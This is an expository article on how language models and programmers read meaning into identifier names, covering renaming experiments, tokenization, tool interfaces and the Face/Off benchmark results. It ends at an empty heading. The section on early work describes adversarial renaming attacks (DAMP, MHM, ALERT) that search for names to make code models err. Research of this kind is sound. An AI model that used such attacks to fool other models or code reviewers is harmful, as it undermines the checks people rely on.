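# How language models read meaning and instructions into identifier names in code and tools

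## What identifiers are and how a model reads them

An identifier is a name that a person chooses for some part of a program, such as a variable, function, class, parameter, tool or data field. The programming language limits which characters the name may contain (usually letters, digits and underscores, with no digit at the start), and the programmer decides the rest. Compilers and interpreters, the software that turns source code into a running program, mostly attach no meaning to the spelling. By the time a compiled program runs, memory addresses have often replaced the names. Spelling does affect how a program works in a few languages. Go makes a name public if it starts with a capital letter, and Fortran by default treats a variable as an integer if its name starts with a letter from I to N.

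Large language models learn from huge collections of prose and code, and they process an identifier's name as text like any other. The words in the name can change how a model describes what the code does, and sometimes what the model does next. Programmers now let these models edit software and operate tools over many steps, so it matters how much the models rely on those words compared with the code itself.

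### Renaming without changing behaviour

OpenDSA's *Alpha-Conversion*, a chapter of an online textbook from Virginia Tech, uses a function with one parameter, `x`, that returns `2 + x - y * x`. The caller supplies the value of `x`, so the name is only a placeholder, and the function behaves the same if the programmer renames it `time` or `t`. This kind of renaming is formally called alpha-conversion. Semantics-preserving renaming is a broader term for replacing a name everywhere it refers to the same thing, so that the program behaves as before.

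The new name must also be one that the function does not already use. In the textbook's function, `y` gets its value from outside the function. If the programmer renames `x` to `y`, the function returns `2 + y - y * y` and no longer uses the outside value. OpenDSA therefore tells students to pick a name that does not already occur in the body of the function.

All of this assumes that whoever renames something can find and change every use of the name, and often they cannot. Renaming is usually safe in Android apps, but it can fail when an app looks up its own parts by name while it runs. Google's R8 optimizer renames code to make apps smaller, and Pai and Weiss (2025), in *Configure and troubleshoot R8 Keep Rules*, describe switching it on as a critical step before release. R8 works out which code an app uses by following direct calls, but it cannot follow a lookup by name. In one example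 in Android Developers' *Keep rule use cases and examples*, an app fetches a private field by passing the text "secretMessage" to a lookup function. R8 finds no direct reference to the field, so it may remove or rename it, which crashes the app. Developers prevent this with a "keep rule", a line that tells R8 to leave a particular name alone.

Renaming an identifier can also break something without causing a crash. The Python testing tool pytest finds test functions by the prefix "test", according to its *Good Integration Practices*. If someone renames `test_total` to `check_total`, pytest no longer runs the function, so a bug that the test used to catch can go unnoticed while all the remaining tests pass.

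Names from external libraries pose a different problem because they are defined outside the code being renamed. Changing such a name where it is used makes it refer to nothing, or to something else. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) therefore leave these names unchanged in the standard tests of their renaming framework, Face/Off. A programmer can work around the problem by adding a line that gives the library function a new local name. But the old name still appears once and the code is a line longer, so a comparison with the original no longer isolates the effect of renaming.

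Renaming a parameter in a public interface is risky because the developer doesn't have access to all the code that calls it. Python normally lets a caller pass an argument by the parameter's name, as in `total_price(prices=basket)`. Once somebody has written that, renaming `prices` breaks their program. *PEP 570* (Hastings, Galindo Salgado and colleagues, 2018) proposed a remedy that Python adopted in version 3.8. A slash in the parameter list marks every parameter before it as positional only, so callers cannot use those names and the developer can safely change them.

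### One function under four namings

The following Python function adds up a list of prices. It appears first with its original names, then with near-synonyms, then with anonymous names (placeholders that give no hint of purpose), and finally with misleading names (real words that suggest a different behaviour). The function name in the last version, `compute_max`, comes from *When Names Disappear* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025), which gives it as an example of a misleading name for a function that sums.

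```python
# original
def total_price(prices):
    total = 0
    for price in prices:
        total = total + price
    return total

# near-synonym
def sum_costs(costs):
    amount = 0
    for cost in costs:
        amount = amount + cost
    return amount

# anonymous
def func0(var0):
    var1 = 0
    for var2 in var0:
        var1 = var1 + var2
    return var1

# misleading
def compute_max(readings):
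    highest = 0
    for reading in readings:
        highest = highest + reading
    return highest
```

These versions are the same function to the computer. Given the list 10, 20, 30, each does the same additions in the same order and returns 60. The names would show up only in something like an error message.

A person who reads the original learns that the function computes a sum and that the numbers are prices. The loop confirms that the function computes a sum, but not that the numbers are prices, since the same code would add up rainfall or exam marks. The near-synonyms preserve most of this meaning but lose some, because a shop's costs are what it pays and its prices are what it charges.

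With anonymous names, a programmer can still work out in a few seconds that the code computes a sum, but can't tell that the values are prices unless another part of the program shows it. In the misleading version, a hurried reader may trust the name `compute_max`, but a careful one will see that `highest = highest + reading` adds values without comparing them, and conclude that the name is wrong.

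A language model has the same evidence. From the original version, it can learn both the operation and the subject matter, and the name and the loop agree. From the anonymous version, it can work out the operation by following the loop, which is easy in four lines but harder in longer code. Le and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a Python class that implements the game Minesweeper. The model identified the game and described how a player wins when the class had its original names, but when the names were obscured, it described updates to a grid line by line and never mentioned a game. In the misleading version of the function, the name contradicts the loop. The loop is right, but a model will recognize this only if it gives the loop more weight than the name.

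### Names as word pieces

A compiler divides source code into units according to the language's grammar, so `x+1` always yields an identifier, an operator and a number, with or without spaces. A language model receives its input through a tokenizer, a program that cuts text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary. The usual kind builds that vocabulary by starting from single characters or bytes and merging the sequences that occur together most often. Li, Deng and Nie (2025) point out in *TokDrift* that tokenizers for code models learn their pieces from a mixture of natural language and code, without regard for grammar.

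A long identifier therefore usually reaches the model in several pieces. *On the Effect of Token Merging on Pre-trained Models for Code* (2025) gives the example of `getUserDetails`, which may become "get", "User" and "Details". The model turns each piece into a list of numbers, which is the same wherever that piece occurs, and processes the pieces in order. The piece "price" can come from a variable, a comment or a sentence in the user's request, so the model can use what it has learned about prices from ordinary prose when it reads `total_price`. The input doesn't separately mark words that have no effect on the program, so a model can distinguish them only if it has learned to.

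Tokenizers do not always split code between words. In one case from Li and colleagues, the tokenizer split `.factorial` in a function call into ".factor" and "ial", and the model translated the program incorrectly into another language. Adding a space after the dot, which makes no difference to the compiler, produced the tokens "." and "factorial", and the model then translated the program correctly.

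Models can usefully read names as words because programmers don't choose names at random, and a large body of work on statistical models of code relies on this. *A Survey of Machine Learning for Big Code and Naturalness* (2017) describes the naturalness hypothesis, which holds that software is a form of human communication, that collections of code share statistical properties with collections of prose, and that toolmakers can use those properties. Hindle and colleagues found the first evidence for it in 2012, when models built for natural language worked surprisingly well on source code.

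*Do People Prefer "Natural" code?* (2019) cites estimates that code is 8 to 16 times more predictable than English, even though code has a larger vocabulary because programmers keep inventing identifiers. Code's rigid grammar explains only part of the difference. In *Studying the Difference Between Natural and Programming Language Corpora* (2018), Java remained significantly more repetitive than English after several kinds of adjustment for syntax.

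These figures measure how easily a model can guess the next piece of code, not how often a function's name describes its behaviour correctly, which is what would justify trusting names. Shen and colleagues call names statistically informative in ordinary code but don't count how often they are correct either. The claim is still plausible, because programmers choose names largely so that others can follow the code, and wrong names would make a codebase hard to maintain. It will hold better in some kinds of code than in others. Le and colleagues compared two collections of Python programs and found that the median variable name was about eight characters long in code written as ordinary classes, but about two in solutions to programming contests, where names like `a`, `b` and `n` are customary.

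The body of a piece of self-contained code determines what it computes, so a reader who could trace every line without error would learn nothing more about the computation from the names. Names help readers who trace imperfectly or want to save effort, which includes most programmers and every current model. Names may also be the only evidence of what the code is for. Relying on them is therefore usually sensible, but it causes problems when they are missing or wrong.

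### The tool interface

Tools take this dependence further. An agent is a language model that works through a task over many steps, and a tool is a function that the surrounding software will run on its behalf, for instance to search a database or send an email. The agent sees the tool through its interface: a name, a description in prose, and a list of parameters with their types. Formats differ between suppliers, but a typical entry looks something like this:

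```json
{
  "name": "get_order_total",
  "description": "Returns the sum of all item prices in an order, in euros.",
  "parameters": {
    "order_id": {"type": "string"},
    "include_tax": {"type": "boolean"}
  }
}
```

The types restrict the agent to sending text for `order_id` and true or false for `include_tax`. The agent learns what the tool does mostly from the tool's name and description and from the parameter names, all of which are words that somebody chose. `include_tax` has no description of its own, so its name is the only explanation the agent gets.

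A model can check whether the name `compute_max` is accurate by reading the function's loop. An agent normally can't see the code behind a tool such as `get_order_total`, so it can only compare the name with the description, or call the tool and inspect the result. A trial call may be harmful if the tool deletes files or transfers money.

Software also looks up tool names at run time. For example, the agent writes `get_order_total` and its arguments, and the surrounding program finds the matching function. A developer can show the agent a different name without changing what the tool does, as long as the lookup changes too.

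### Semantic and directive signals

So far, names have served as semantic signals, or evidence of what something is or does. The name `total_price` suggests that a function adds up prices, and a model that writes "computes the total price" in a summary has used that signal. The signal is false if the function's code does something else.

A name can also work as a directive signal, changing what the model does as an instruction would. The clearest cases come from schema keys, which are the field names in a structured output format such as JSON. Le (2026), in *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding*, had models solve mathematics problems and write their reasoning into a field named either "steps" or "Solve the problem step by step, showing all reasoning and intermediate steps". The longer name is an instruction, so a model can follow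 it or fail to, but it is neither true nor false. A model writes a field's name before its content, so the name was already in the text when the model began its reasoning. Changing the wording raised the accuracy of some models and lowered that of others.

One name can be both. `deprecated_total` describes the status of a function, and it also discourages anyone, human or model, from calling it.

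### What a renaming experiment can show

To measure how much a model depends on names, researchers take programs for which they know the right answer and consistently rename the identifiers, producing versions like the four above. They check that the programs still behave the same, either by running tests or by confirming that the parsed versions differ only in names. Then they give the model the same task on every version and compare the scores. Because the operations are the same, any difference beyond chance must come from the new names.

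A lower score under misleading names doesn't prove that the model relied on them. Suppose a model describes 90 out of 100 functions correctly under the original names and 60 under misleading ones. It may have needed the good names, or it may have been able to manage without any names but relied on the false ones. The anonymous version helps to separate these explanations. If the score there is also about 60, the loss of the good names is enough to explain the drop, whereas a score of 85 would mean that the misleading names caused most of it.

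Even then, odd combinations of names and code might cause errors that are unrelated to what the name means. Shen and colleagues therefore argue for inspecting the errors as well as the score. A model that describes the summing loop as "returns the highest reading" has followed the name, while one that describes it as sorting a list has made some other mistake.

Scoring can also mislead, because many tests of code summaries count the words that a model's summary shares with a reference summary written by a person. If the reference is "computes the total price", then "adds up the numbers in a list" loses marks, even though it is the best possible answer for the anonymous version.

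Finally, new names change the word pieces as well as the meaning. To isolate this effect, Li and colleagues changed only the spacing of programs or the casing of names, for example from `triangle_area` to `TRIANGLE_AREA`. They tested nine open models on repairing, explaining and translating code. Changing the casing moved average accuracy by less than one percentage point, but answers that flip in opposite directions cancel out in an average. Across all the rewrites, the strongest model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, switched between a right and a wrong result in 6.09% of the cases where the input had changed. Casing alone is therefore unlikely to explain a fall of twenty points after renaming. But placeholders such as `var0` alter the pieces far more than capital letters do, and a difference of two or three points may have nothing to do with what the names mean.

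## Experiments with human programmers

Researchers have also run renaming experiments on people, measuring how well or how fast programmers understand the code. The results provide a baseline for language models. If people also do worse when names are poor, a model's errors on renamed code may come from an ordinary way of reading rather than a defect specific to machines.

### Full words, abbreviations and single letters

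In *Effective Identifier Names for Comprehension and Memory*, Lawrie, Morrell and colleagues used twelve functions, half from textbooks and half from production code. Each function had three versions, with identifiers made of single letters, abbreviations or full words. For example, the main array in a function that finds prime numbers was named `pn`, `isPriNum` or `isPrimeNumber`. Participants read one version of each function for a minute or two, then described its purpose without looking back. Two of the researchers marked each description from 0 to 5. Of the 128 participants, 80 finished all twelve functions.

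Full words led to the best descriptions, but in many cases the difference between full words and abbreviations was not statistically significant. Names with fewer syllables were also easier to remember, so Lawrie and colleagues suggest that a well-chosen abbreviation is sometimes preferable.

In a 2017 experiment by Hofmeister, Siegmund and Holt, 72 professional C# developers found defects in short pieces of code 19% faster on average when identifiers were full words than when they were single letters or abbreviations. The developers were no faster with abbreviations than with single letters, which is hard to reconcile with Lawrie's result. Wilson (2021), in *Abbreviated vs. Full-Word Identifier Names*, compares this experiment with two others from the same year that found no effect. In one of them, Scanniello and colleagues had 100 participants fix faults in C and Java, and abbreviations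 made no difference to their effort or success. Wilson concludes that the question is probably not worth worrying about.

Beniamini, Gingichashvili and colleagues report the other null result in *Meaningful Identifier Names*. They found no significant difference in people's ability to modify code when its variables had single-letter names. One possible reason, suggested by their survey, is that programmers strongly associate certain letters with certain types and meanings. A loop counter called `i` therefore conveys more than one called `var0`, and replacing words with familiar letters in an experiment removes only part of the information.

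*Descriptive Compound Identifier Names Improve Source Code Comprehension* (Schankin, Berger and colleagues, 2018) compared short names such as `result` with descriptive compounds such as `convertedInput`. The 88 Java developers in the analysis each searched four 27-line snippets for a defect. Two defects were semantic (the code ran but did the wrong thing) and two were syntax errors, such as a missing bracket. With compound names, developers found the semantic defects about 29.5 seconds (14%) sooner. The effect was small (a standardised difference of 0.27) and only just statistically significant, and naming style explained about 2% of the variation in times. Naming style had no detectable effect on finding syntax errors, which a reader can do without knowing what the code is for.

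Experienced programmers accounted for most of the gain. Their average time fell from 208 seconds to 160, while that of less experienced programmers fell from 238 to 226, a change that could easily be chance. Schankin and colleagues caution that analysing the groups separately cannot establish that they differ. One explanation they offer is that descriptive names remind experienced readers of knowledge that novices lack. If so, descriptive names help most when the reader already knows a lot about the subject.

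Search time is an imperfect measure of understanding. In one snippet, the defect was a call to `lowercaseFirstLetter` where the program needed `capitalizeFirstLetter`. A reader could suspect the mistake from the names alone, which may account for part of the time saved. The researchers also excluded anyone who needed more than ten minutes or three attempts, which removed the people who struggled most.

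### Beacons and false first readings

A beacon is a familiar feature of code, such as a variable name or a standard loop, from which a programmer can guess the code's purpose. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension*, describe two ways of reading code. In top-down comprehension, the programmer guesses the purpose from beacons and doesn't have to read every line. In bottom-up comprehension, the programmer works through unfamiliar code statement by statement and gradually groups the details. They cite a brain-imaging study by Siegmund and colleagues in which people predicted the output of code. The relevant brain areas were significantly less active when the code contained meaningful cues.

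A beacon can also mislead. In *Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension*, Avidan and Feitelson asked nine professional developers to explain six methods from widely used Java libraries, with the method names hidden. Each developer saw the original variable names from the start for some methods. For the others, they first saw consecutive letters (`a`, `b`, `c`) and received the real names in two stages. The ranges below show how long the developers took to reach an answer.

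| Method | Original names from the start | Letters first |
|---|---|---|
| `reverse` | 2.5–8 min | 7–19 min |
| `indexOfAny` | 2–7 min | 12.5–22 min |
| `substringsBetween` | 6–15 min | 15–18 min |
| `repeat` | 3.5–6.5 min | 5–11 min |
| `replaceChars` | 4.5–10 min, 2 of 4 wrong | 8–12 min, all right |
| `abbreviateMiddle` | one wrong, one gave up after 21 min | about the same time, all right |

Good names clearly helped with the first three methods. In `reverse`, the code subtracts 1 from the end of the range because the range excludes its last index. Everyone who started with letters in place of names missed this until they saw the parameter name `endIndexExclusive`, even though the subtraction had been visible from the start.

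In `replaceChars`, by contrast, the original names were misleading. The method takes a text and two strings, `searchChars` and `replaceChars`, and replaces each character of the text that appears in `searchChars` with the character at the same position in `replaceChars`. Given "back", "ab" and "xy", it returns "yxck". Three of the four people who saw the original names first assumed that it replaced one whole string with another, which would leave "back" unchanged. One corrected this after studying the code, and the other two kept their first interpretation.

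Avidan and Feitelson conclude that misleading names can be worse than meaningless ones. The design supports a slightly narrower claim, because people who started with letters in place of names eventually saw the real names. In `replaceChars`, they always understood the method after receiving the first set of names. They had already studied the code by then, so the experiment may show the benefit of reading the code before seeing the names as much as the benefit of having no names. The groups were also tiny, with only a handful of people per method.

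Avidan and Feitelson chose the six methods for other reasons and discovered afterwards that half of them already had problematic names. Six methods are too few to estimate how common such names are, but the code came from popular libraries. Their result also fits older research on program comprehension, cited by Shen and colleagues, in which misleading beacons induced false initial interpretations.

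Arnaoudova and colleagues introduced the term linguistic antipatterns for names that mislead in this way. Feitelson, Mizrahi and colleagues write in *How Developers Choose Names* (2021) that such a name may not match the code in type, number or behaviour, as when a method called `set` returns a value. `abbreviateMiddle` has a type mismatch, since the misspelled variable name `targetSting` suggests text but the variable holds an integer. Feitelson and colleagues also cite Fakhoury and colleagues, who combined brain imaging with eye tracking and found that linguistic antipatterns were associated with higher cognitive load.

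### How programmers choose names

A name is good evidence only if the reader takes it to mean what its author meant. Feitelson and colleagues tested this in their main experiment, where 234 students and professional developers read descriptions of programming situations, then invented names or interpreted names that the researchers supplied. People tend to reuse words from a description, so the researchers wrote many of the descriptions in Hebrew, while participants named things in English as usual.

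Across 47 naming questions, the median probability that two people would choose the same name was 6.9%. The researchers estimated it by squaring the share of people who chose each name and adding the squares:

$$P = \sum_i p_i^2$$

In one scenario, a mouse searches a maze for cheese. The 35 people who read the description in Hebrew were asked to name the data structure that records where the mouse has been. They produced 26 different names, and seven people chose the most popular one. By the study's formula, the probability of two people choosing the same name was 6.9%. The formula overstates agreement in small groups because it counts each person as agreeing with themselves. Counting only pairs of different people lowers the figure to about 4%. People agreed far more often when there was an obvious choice. For example, 28 of the 35 gave the maze the same name.

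People were much better at understanding names chosen by others than they would have been at predicting them. Of 100 people who explained `arrangeFilesByName(files)`, 98 expected it to sort a list of files, but they disagreed about what it would return. Sixty-nine thought it would return the sorted list, while 29 thought it might return nothing. The disagreement over `pay(hours, rate)` was more serious, because 49 people thought it calculated the amount owed and 36 thought it transferred the money.

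Names in these experiments therefore conveyed general purpose well but exact behaviour poorly. A programmer can read the code of a function named `pay` to check whether it moves any money, but an agent usually cannot read the code of a tool.

Later experiments with different methods also found low agreement on names. *Using Non-Verbal Expressions as a Tool in Naming Research* (Regev, Soloveitchik and Feitelson, 2021) replaced key words in the descriptions with emojis and small pictures. Its 46 respondents used more varied words than people who had read English descriptions. Most questions were clear, but only 44% understood what they were naming in a question about the difficulty of a game, so confusion may explain some of the variety.

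In *Reproducing, Extending, and Analyzing Naming Experiments*, Alpern, Lazer and colleagues (2024) gave people real code with meaningless variable names and asked for better ones. This let them study local variables and parameters, which are difficult to ask about using only a verbal description. As in the original study, they found that two developers seldom choose the same name and that experienced developers use slightly longer names. Developers disagreed partly about which ideas to include in a name. In the original study, for instance, nearly everyone who named a monthly limit included "max", but only some mentioned the month.

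Feitelson and colleagues also tried to improve names by teaching people to choose the concepts first, then the words, then their order. Independent judges preferred the resulting names by two to one. Alpern and colleagues confirmed that this training helped, while just telling people that longer names are better did not help. Feitelson is an author of all three studies, but Alpern and colleagues report a replication by Mi and colleagues, who used Chinese descriptions and got largely the same results.

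### People and models given the same code

Nguyen and colleagues ran an experiment that other researchers could repeat with language models. They gave 50 computer science undergraduates short Python and JavaScript functions, each with a specific input, and asked for the exact output. Each student had 75 minutes to answer twelve questions with pencil and paper. The 20 functions had their original variable names, anonymous names, or misleading names borrowed from unrelated code. For example, `fibfib`, a variation on the Fibonacci sequence, became `smoothArea`. Other versions rearranged the control flow, the order in which the program runs its steps.

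*Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) then tested seven open models on the same functions and inputs. The table gives the share of correct answers for the students and the three strongest models. The other four scored below 14% in every version, too low for a drop to be informative.

| Reader | Original names | Anonymous names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
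| 50 students | 40.5% | 38.7% | 38.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.8% | 64.2% | 51.8% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 45.0% | 44.0% | 34.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.6% | 23.4% | 12.4% |

The students' scores barely changed, but this is weak evidence that names don't matter to people. Nguyen and colleagues replaced the function's own name with `myFunct` in every version except the misleading one, so the students never saw the original function name, which is often the most informative. The averages also combine opposite results from the two languages. In JavaScript, accuracy fell from 43% with the original names to 21% with anonymous names and 26% with misleading ones. In Python, it rose from 38% with the original names to 53% with anonymous names and 50% with misleading ones. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the original Python names encouraged wrong guesses, but each percentage is based on only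 47 to 67 answers, so chance may explain much of the pattern.

Students spent about 140 seconds on a function with its original names and roughly a minute longer on any altered version. In most versions, correct answers tended to be faster than wrong ones, but with misleading names they were slower. This fits the idea that quick readers trusted the misleading names while slower readers checked them against the code. However, the students set their own pace, so the experiment cannot show that slowing down caused the better answers.

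The two strongest models lost 11 to 12 percentage points under misleading names and almost nothing under anonymous ones. Students' accuracy fell by only two points under misleading names, but this doesn't establish that models are easier to mislead than people. The student figures come from 106 to 131 answers per version, so the difference between two versions has a margin of error of about 12 points, and students could have lost as much as the models did. Most of the DeepSeek model's loss came from JavaScript, where it dropped from 58% to 38%, compared with a drop from 70% to 65% in Python.

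Absolute scores are even harder to compare. The model scores are averages over 21 prompts, some of which limited the answer to 50 tokens or added distracting code, while the students all worked under the same conditions. Comparing scores within a row of the table is therefore fairer than comparing them between rows.

Le and colleagues also report that "expert" programmers did best with misleading names, at 55.6%, and that no model showed this pattern. The experts were the more experienced of the same undergraduates, and 55.6% is about 15 correct answers out of 27. Showing that expertise protects people against bad names would require a much larger group, including professionals.

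A separate analysis compared which items were difficult for people and for models. For the four models trained to reason at length before answering, the rank correlation with human accuracy was between 0.30 and 0.47, where 1 would mean an identical order of difficulty and 0 no relation. For the other three it was 0.10 or less. Phi-4 Mini had the highest correlation but got at most 6% of the answers right, so a shared order of difficulty doesn't require similar skill. It also doesn't necessarily mean that people and models read names in the same way, since long calculations are hard for both.

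Models and people may also differ in how they respond to poor names. On another set of 50 problems, the models used an average of 911 reasoning tokens per correct answer with original names, 925 with anonymous names and 962 with misleading ones, at most a 6% increase. The students had spent over 40% more time on altered code. This only hints that people become more careful when names are unhelpful and that these models did so to a much lesser extent, because the problems were different and token counts don't measure time.

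The models date from 2023 to 2025 and have at most eight billion parameters, so they are far weaker than the ones that now run coding agents. Their results are more useful for comparing patterns than abilities. They show that some models and some people can use names as evidence and that both can go wrong when the names are false, but they don't establish which group is easier to mislead. Shen and colleagues argue that neither people nor models should be expected to ignore names, and that the useful question is how readers revise their conclusions when a name conflicts with other evidence.

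## Renaming experiments on summarising, searching and completing code

### Early work, 2019 to 2023

Before chatbots could write programs, researchers trained small neural networks to do single tasks with code, such as sorting programs by the problem they solve or flagging functions with security flaws. Most of the first renaming experiments on these models were attacks, in which researchers searched for a new name that would make a correct model wrong. *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code* (2019) describes an attack called DAMP. While training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its error, DAMP keeps the parameters fixed and searches for a variable name that pushes the model towards a wrong label.

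DAMP requires access to the model's parameters. An attack called MHM, from Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Adversarial Examples for Holding Robustness of Source Code Processing Models*, needs only the model's outputs. It picks an identifier at random, proposes a random new name, and checks how confident the model still is in the correct label. If $C(x)$ is that confidence for the current program $x$ and $C(x')$ is the confidence after renaming, MHM keeps the new name with probability

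$$\min\left(1, \frac{1 - C(x')}{1 - C(x)}\right)$$

It therefore always keeps a name that lowers the confidence, and sometimes keeps one that raises it, so that the search doesn't get stuck. Zhang and colleagues attacked two models that sorted C and C++ programs into 104 programming problems. High accuracy on ordinary code evidently didn't protect them. ASTNN, which reads a program's syntax tree, was right 98.2% of the time, yet MHM fooled it on 92.1% of the programs it attacked. The other model was 92.9% accurate, and MHM fooled it on 71.3%.

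Many of the names MHM chooses look absurd to a person. In a function called `buffer_empty`, for example, it renamed the parameter `buffer` to `qmp_async_cmd_handler`. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code*, fooled the same model by changing `buffer` to `queue`. Their attack, ALERT, hides the original name, has a code model called CodeBERT suggest replacements, and tries the ones closest in meaning to the original. It fooled CodeBERT in 53.6% of attempts on vulnerability prediction and 27.8% on clone detection, the task of finding pieces of code that do the same thing. *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code* (2023) measured ALERT's average success over three tasks at 20.3%, so these rates depend heavily on the test.

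An attack searches for the most harmful name, so its success rate is a poor measure of how much ordinary bad names hurt a model. Gao, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, instead replaced the identifiers in their test programs with random ones from the same dataset. Scores for guessing a function's name fell by 55.4% on average, and accuracy at sorting programs by what they do fell by 12.3%. Accuracy at spotting defects fell by only 8.9%, from an average of 60.0% to 54.6%, but the task is a yes-or-no question, so the models did little better than guessing.

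In one of their examples, a model correctly named a function "sort", but named it "open" after the researchers changed the variable `arr` to `f`. They suspect that `f` often stood for a file in the training data. Their method, CREAM, makes a second prediction from the names alone and subtracts part of it from the model's overall prediction. This raised CodeBERT's average function-naming score on the renamed programs from 17.9 to 26.1 and barely changed its score on the original ones.

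Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Naming Affect LLMs on Code Analysis Tasks?*, asked whether a model could learn to analyse code without meaningful names. They replaced names with random strings and trained a separate model on each version of the data. Given a documentation comment, each model had to find the matching function among 1,000 candidates. The score was the mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of $1/r$ over all searches, where $r$ is the position of the right answer in the results. It is 100% if the right answer always comes first and 50% if it always comes second.

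| Java names replaced | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|
| None | 70.4% |
| Variables | 67.7% |
| The function's own name | 60.9% |
| Functions that it calls | 69.8% |
| All three | 17.4% |

Made separately, the three replacements lowered performance by a total of 12.6 points, but made together they lowered it by 53. The different kinds of name must carry much of the same information, so a model can do without any one kind as long as the others remain. These models had trained on code with random names, so the 53-point drop came from their failure to learn the task from the rest of the code, not from unfamiliarity with such names.

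### How Face/Off works

Face/Off, a framework from Shen and colleagues, applies renaming to general-purpose language models. It compares each original program with versions whose identifiers are replaced by near-synonyms, anonymous names or misleading names. CodeBERT supplies the near-synonyms, but unlike ALERT, Face/Off doesn't search for the ones that reduce the tested model's performance the most.

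The researchers take the misleading names from another program in the dataset, which they call the donor. They match names by type and order of appearance, so the donor's function name replaces the original function name and its first parameter name replaces the original first parameter name. The new names therefore fit together and suggest one particular wrong purpose. The researchers choose the donor at random, so it occasionally resembles the original program, which makes the test slightly easier.

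Shen and colleagues confirm that the parsed versions differ only in names, and they leave out code in which a name can affect run-time behaviour. They also remove parameter lists, usage examples and web addresses from comments, since these could give away the answer. Where a description mentions the function by name, they change the name there too, which they had to do in only 2 of 600 descriptions.

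The main tests cover four tasks: matching code to descriptions, searching for code, summarising it and completing it. The researchers prompted four chat models (GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2) to do every task except searching. They also trained smaller models for searching and summarising.

### Matching and searching

In the matching task, the model received a function and a short description and had to classify whether they belonged together. Half of the descriptions were the function's own and half came from unrelated functions, so guessing would score 50%.

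| Model | Original | Near-synonym | Anonymous | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.3% | 84.7% | 79.7% | 67.9% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 90.5% | 86.6% | 85.3% | 73.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.0% | 91.8% | 87.6% | 70.6% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 78.3% | 71.5% | 67.6% | 57.2% |

Every model did worse at each step. Shen and colleagues give GPT-3.5-turbo's score with anonymous names as 71.5% elsewhere in the paper, so small differences in that row mean little.

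The models erred mostly by rejecting genuine descriptions. GPT-4o-mini accepted 76.5% of genuine descriptions with original names, 59.5% with anonymous names and 39.2% with misleading ones. It almost never accepted an unrelated description. Llama 3 did so more often with misleading names, accepting 18% of unrelated descriptions.

The anonymous versions still kept the names of library functions. When the researchers also gave these functions new local names, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 79.3% to 75.5%, with a rough adjustment for the extra lines of code.

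Search was more sensitive to renaming. A search model usually converts the query and the code separately into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and ranks the code by how similar its embedding is to the query's. With OpenAI's Text-embedding-3, mean reciprocal rank fell from 91.5% with original names to 72.2% with anonymous names and 47.2% with misleading ones. With misleading names, CodeBERT fell from 93.1% to 37.1%. GraphCodeBERT, which has the same architecture but also receives information about how data moves through the program, fell from 94.0% to 45.8%, so information about structure seems to help a little.

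Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *CLARC*, found the same weakness in newer search models, using C and C++ functions from popular repositories. They had language models write the search queries and told them to leave out identifier names. As a result, simple keyword search scored only 8.2% on functions that depend only on the standard library. An embedding model called OASIS scored 86.5% on the same functions, so the embedding models were doing more than matching identical words. They still did much worse when placeholders such as `func_a` replaced the names, and worse still when the names were random. Extra training improved some models, but the gap between original and anonymous names remained.

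### Summarising

In the summarising task, Shen and colleagues scored each one-sentence summary against a human-written one using ROUGE-L, which is higher when the two share more words in the same order. GPT-4o-mini scored 17.8 with original names, 14.4 with anonymous names and 13.7 with misleading ones. All eight models in this test scored lowest with misleading names.

In another experiment, they shuffled all the tokens in each program, which destroys the code but keeps its words. GPT-3.5-turbo's summaries of the shuffled programs scored 15.0, the same as its summaries of intact code with anonymous names. A model can evidently get much of this score by picking out the topic from the words in the code, without working out what the code does.

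Misleading names shifted the summaries partway toward the donor's description. The summaries resembled that description more than they resembled a random one, but they were still closer to the true description. Function names seem to matter most. When the researchers changed a single identifier, scores were lowest if it was the function's name, even though that name appeared only about once per program and parameters appeared about three times.

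*Bridging Code Graphs and Large Language Models for Better Code Understanding* (2025) used a language model to grade summaries, so the summaries didn't have to share words with a reference. After random renaming, the grade of a fine-tuned model with seven billion parameters fell by 15.2%. The grade of a version that also received a graph of the program's structure fell by only 0.3%. Software derives this graph from the code, so the first model probably missed information that was still in the code.

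Removing names also does more harm when the original names are descriptive. Le and colleagues found that it made summaries of classes with descriptive names much worse but hardly affected summaries of contest programs, where names are already short.

### Completing code

For the completion task, Shen and colleagues used HumanEval, a set of short Python problems with tests. The model received the function's first line and the beginning of its body, without the problem description, and wrote the rest. The table gives Pass@1, the share of problems solved on the first attempt.

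| Model | Original | Near-synonym | Anonymous | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.2% | 76.4% | 83.9% | 73.2% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 86.2% | 83.1% | 89.4% | 57.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 62.2% | 52.3% | 58.3% | 40.9% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 66.9% | 61.4% | 65.4% | 55.5% |

Anonymous names did little harm here, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 did slightly better with them than with the originals. The researchers used only some of HumanEval's 164 problems, so that gain amounts to about five problems at most and could be chance. Still, these models could often continue a function without descriptive names. The opening lines contain operations and values that limit what can sensibly come next.

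All four models did better with anonymous names such as `var0` than with near-synonyms. Shen and colleagues suggest that a near-synonym can bring in associations that an anonymous name doesn't, but they didn't test this. A program chose the near-synonyms, so some may also have been poor substitutes.

In one example, misleading names changed the code that GPT-3.5-turbo wrote. The original function, `mean_absolute_deviation`, begins by computing the mean of a list. The model completed it correctly with the original names and with anonymous ones. Under the donor's names, the function became `even_odd_count` and its first line became `even_count = sum(num) / len(num)`. The model then discarded the average computed in that line and wrote code that counted the even and odd numbers and returned the difference.

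### Missing names and misleading names

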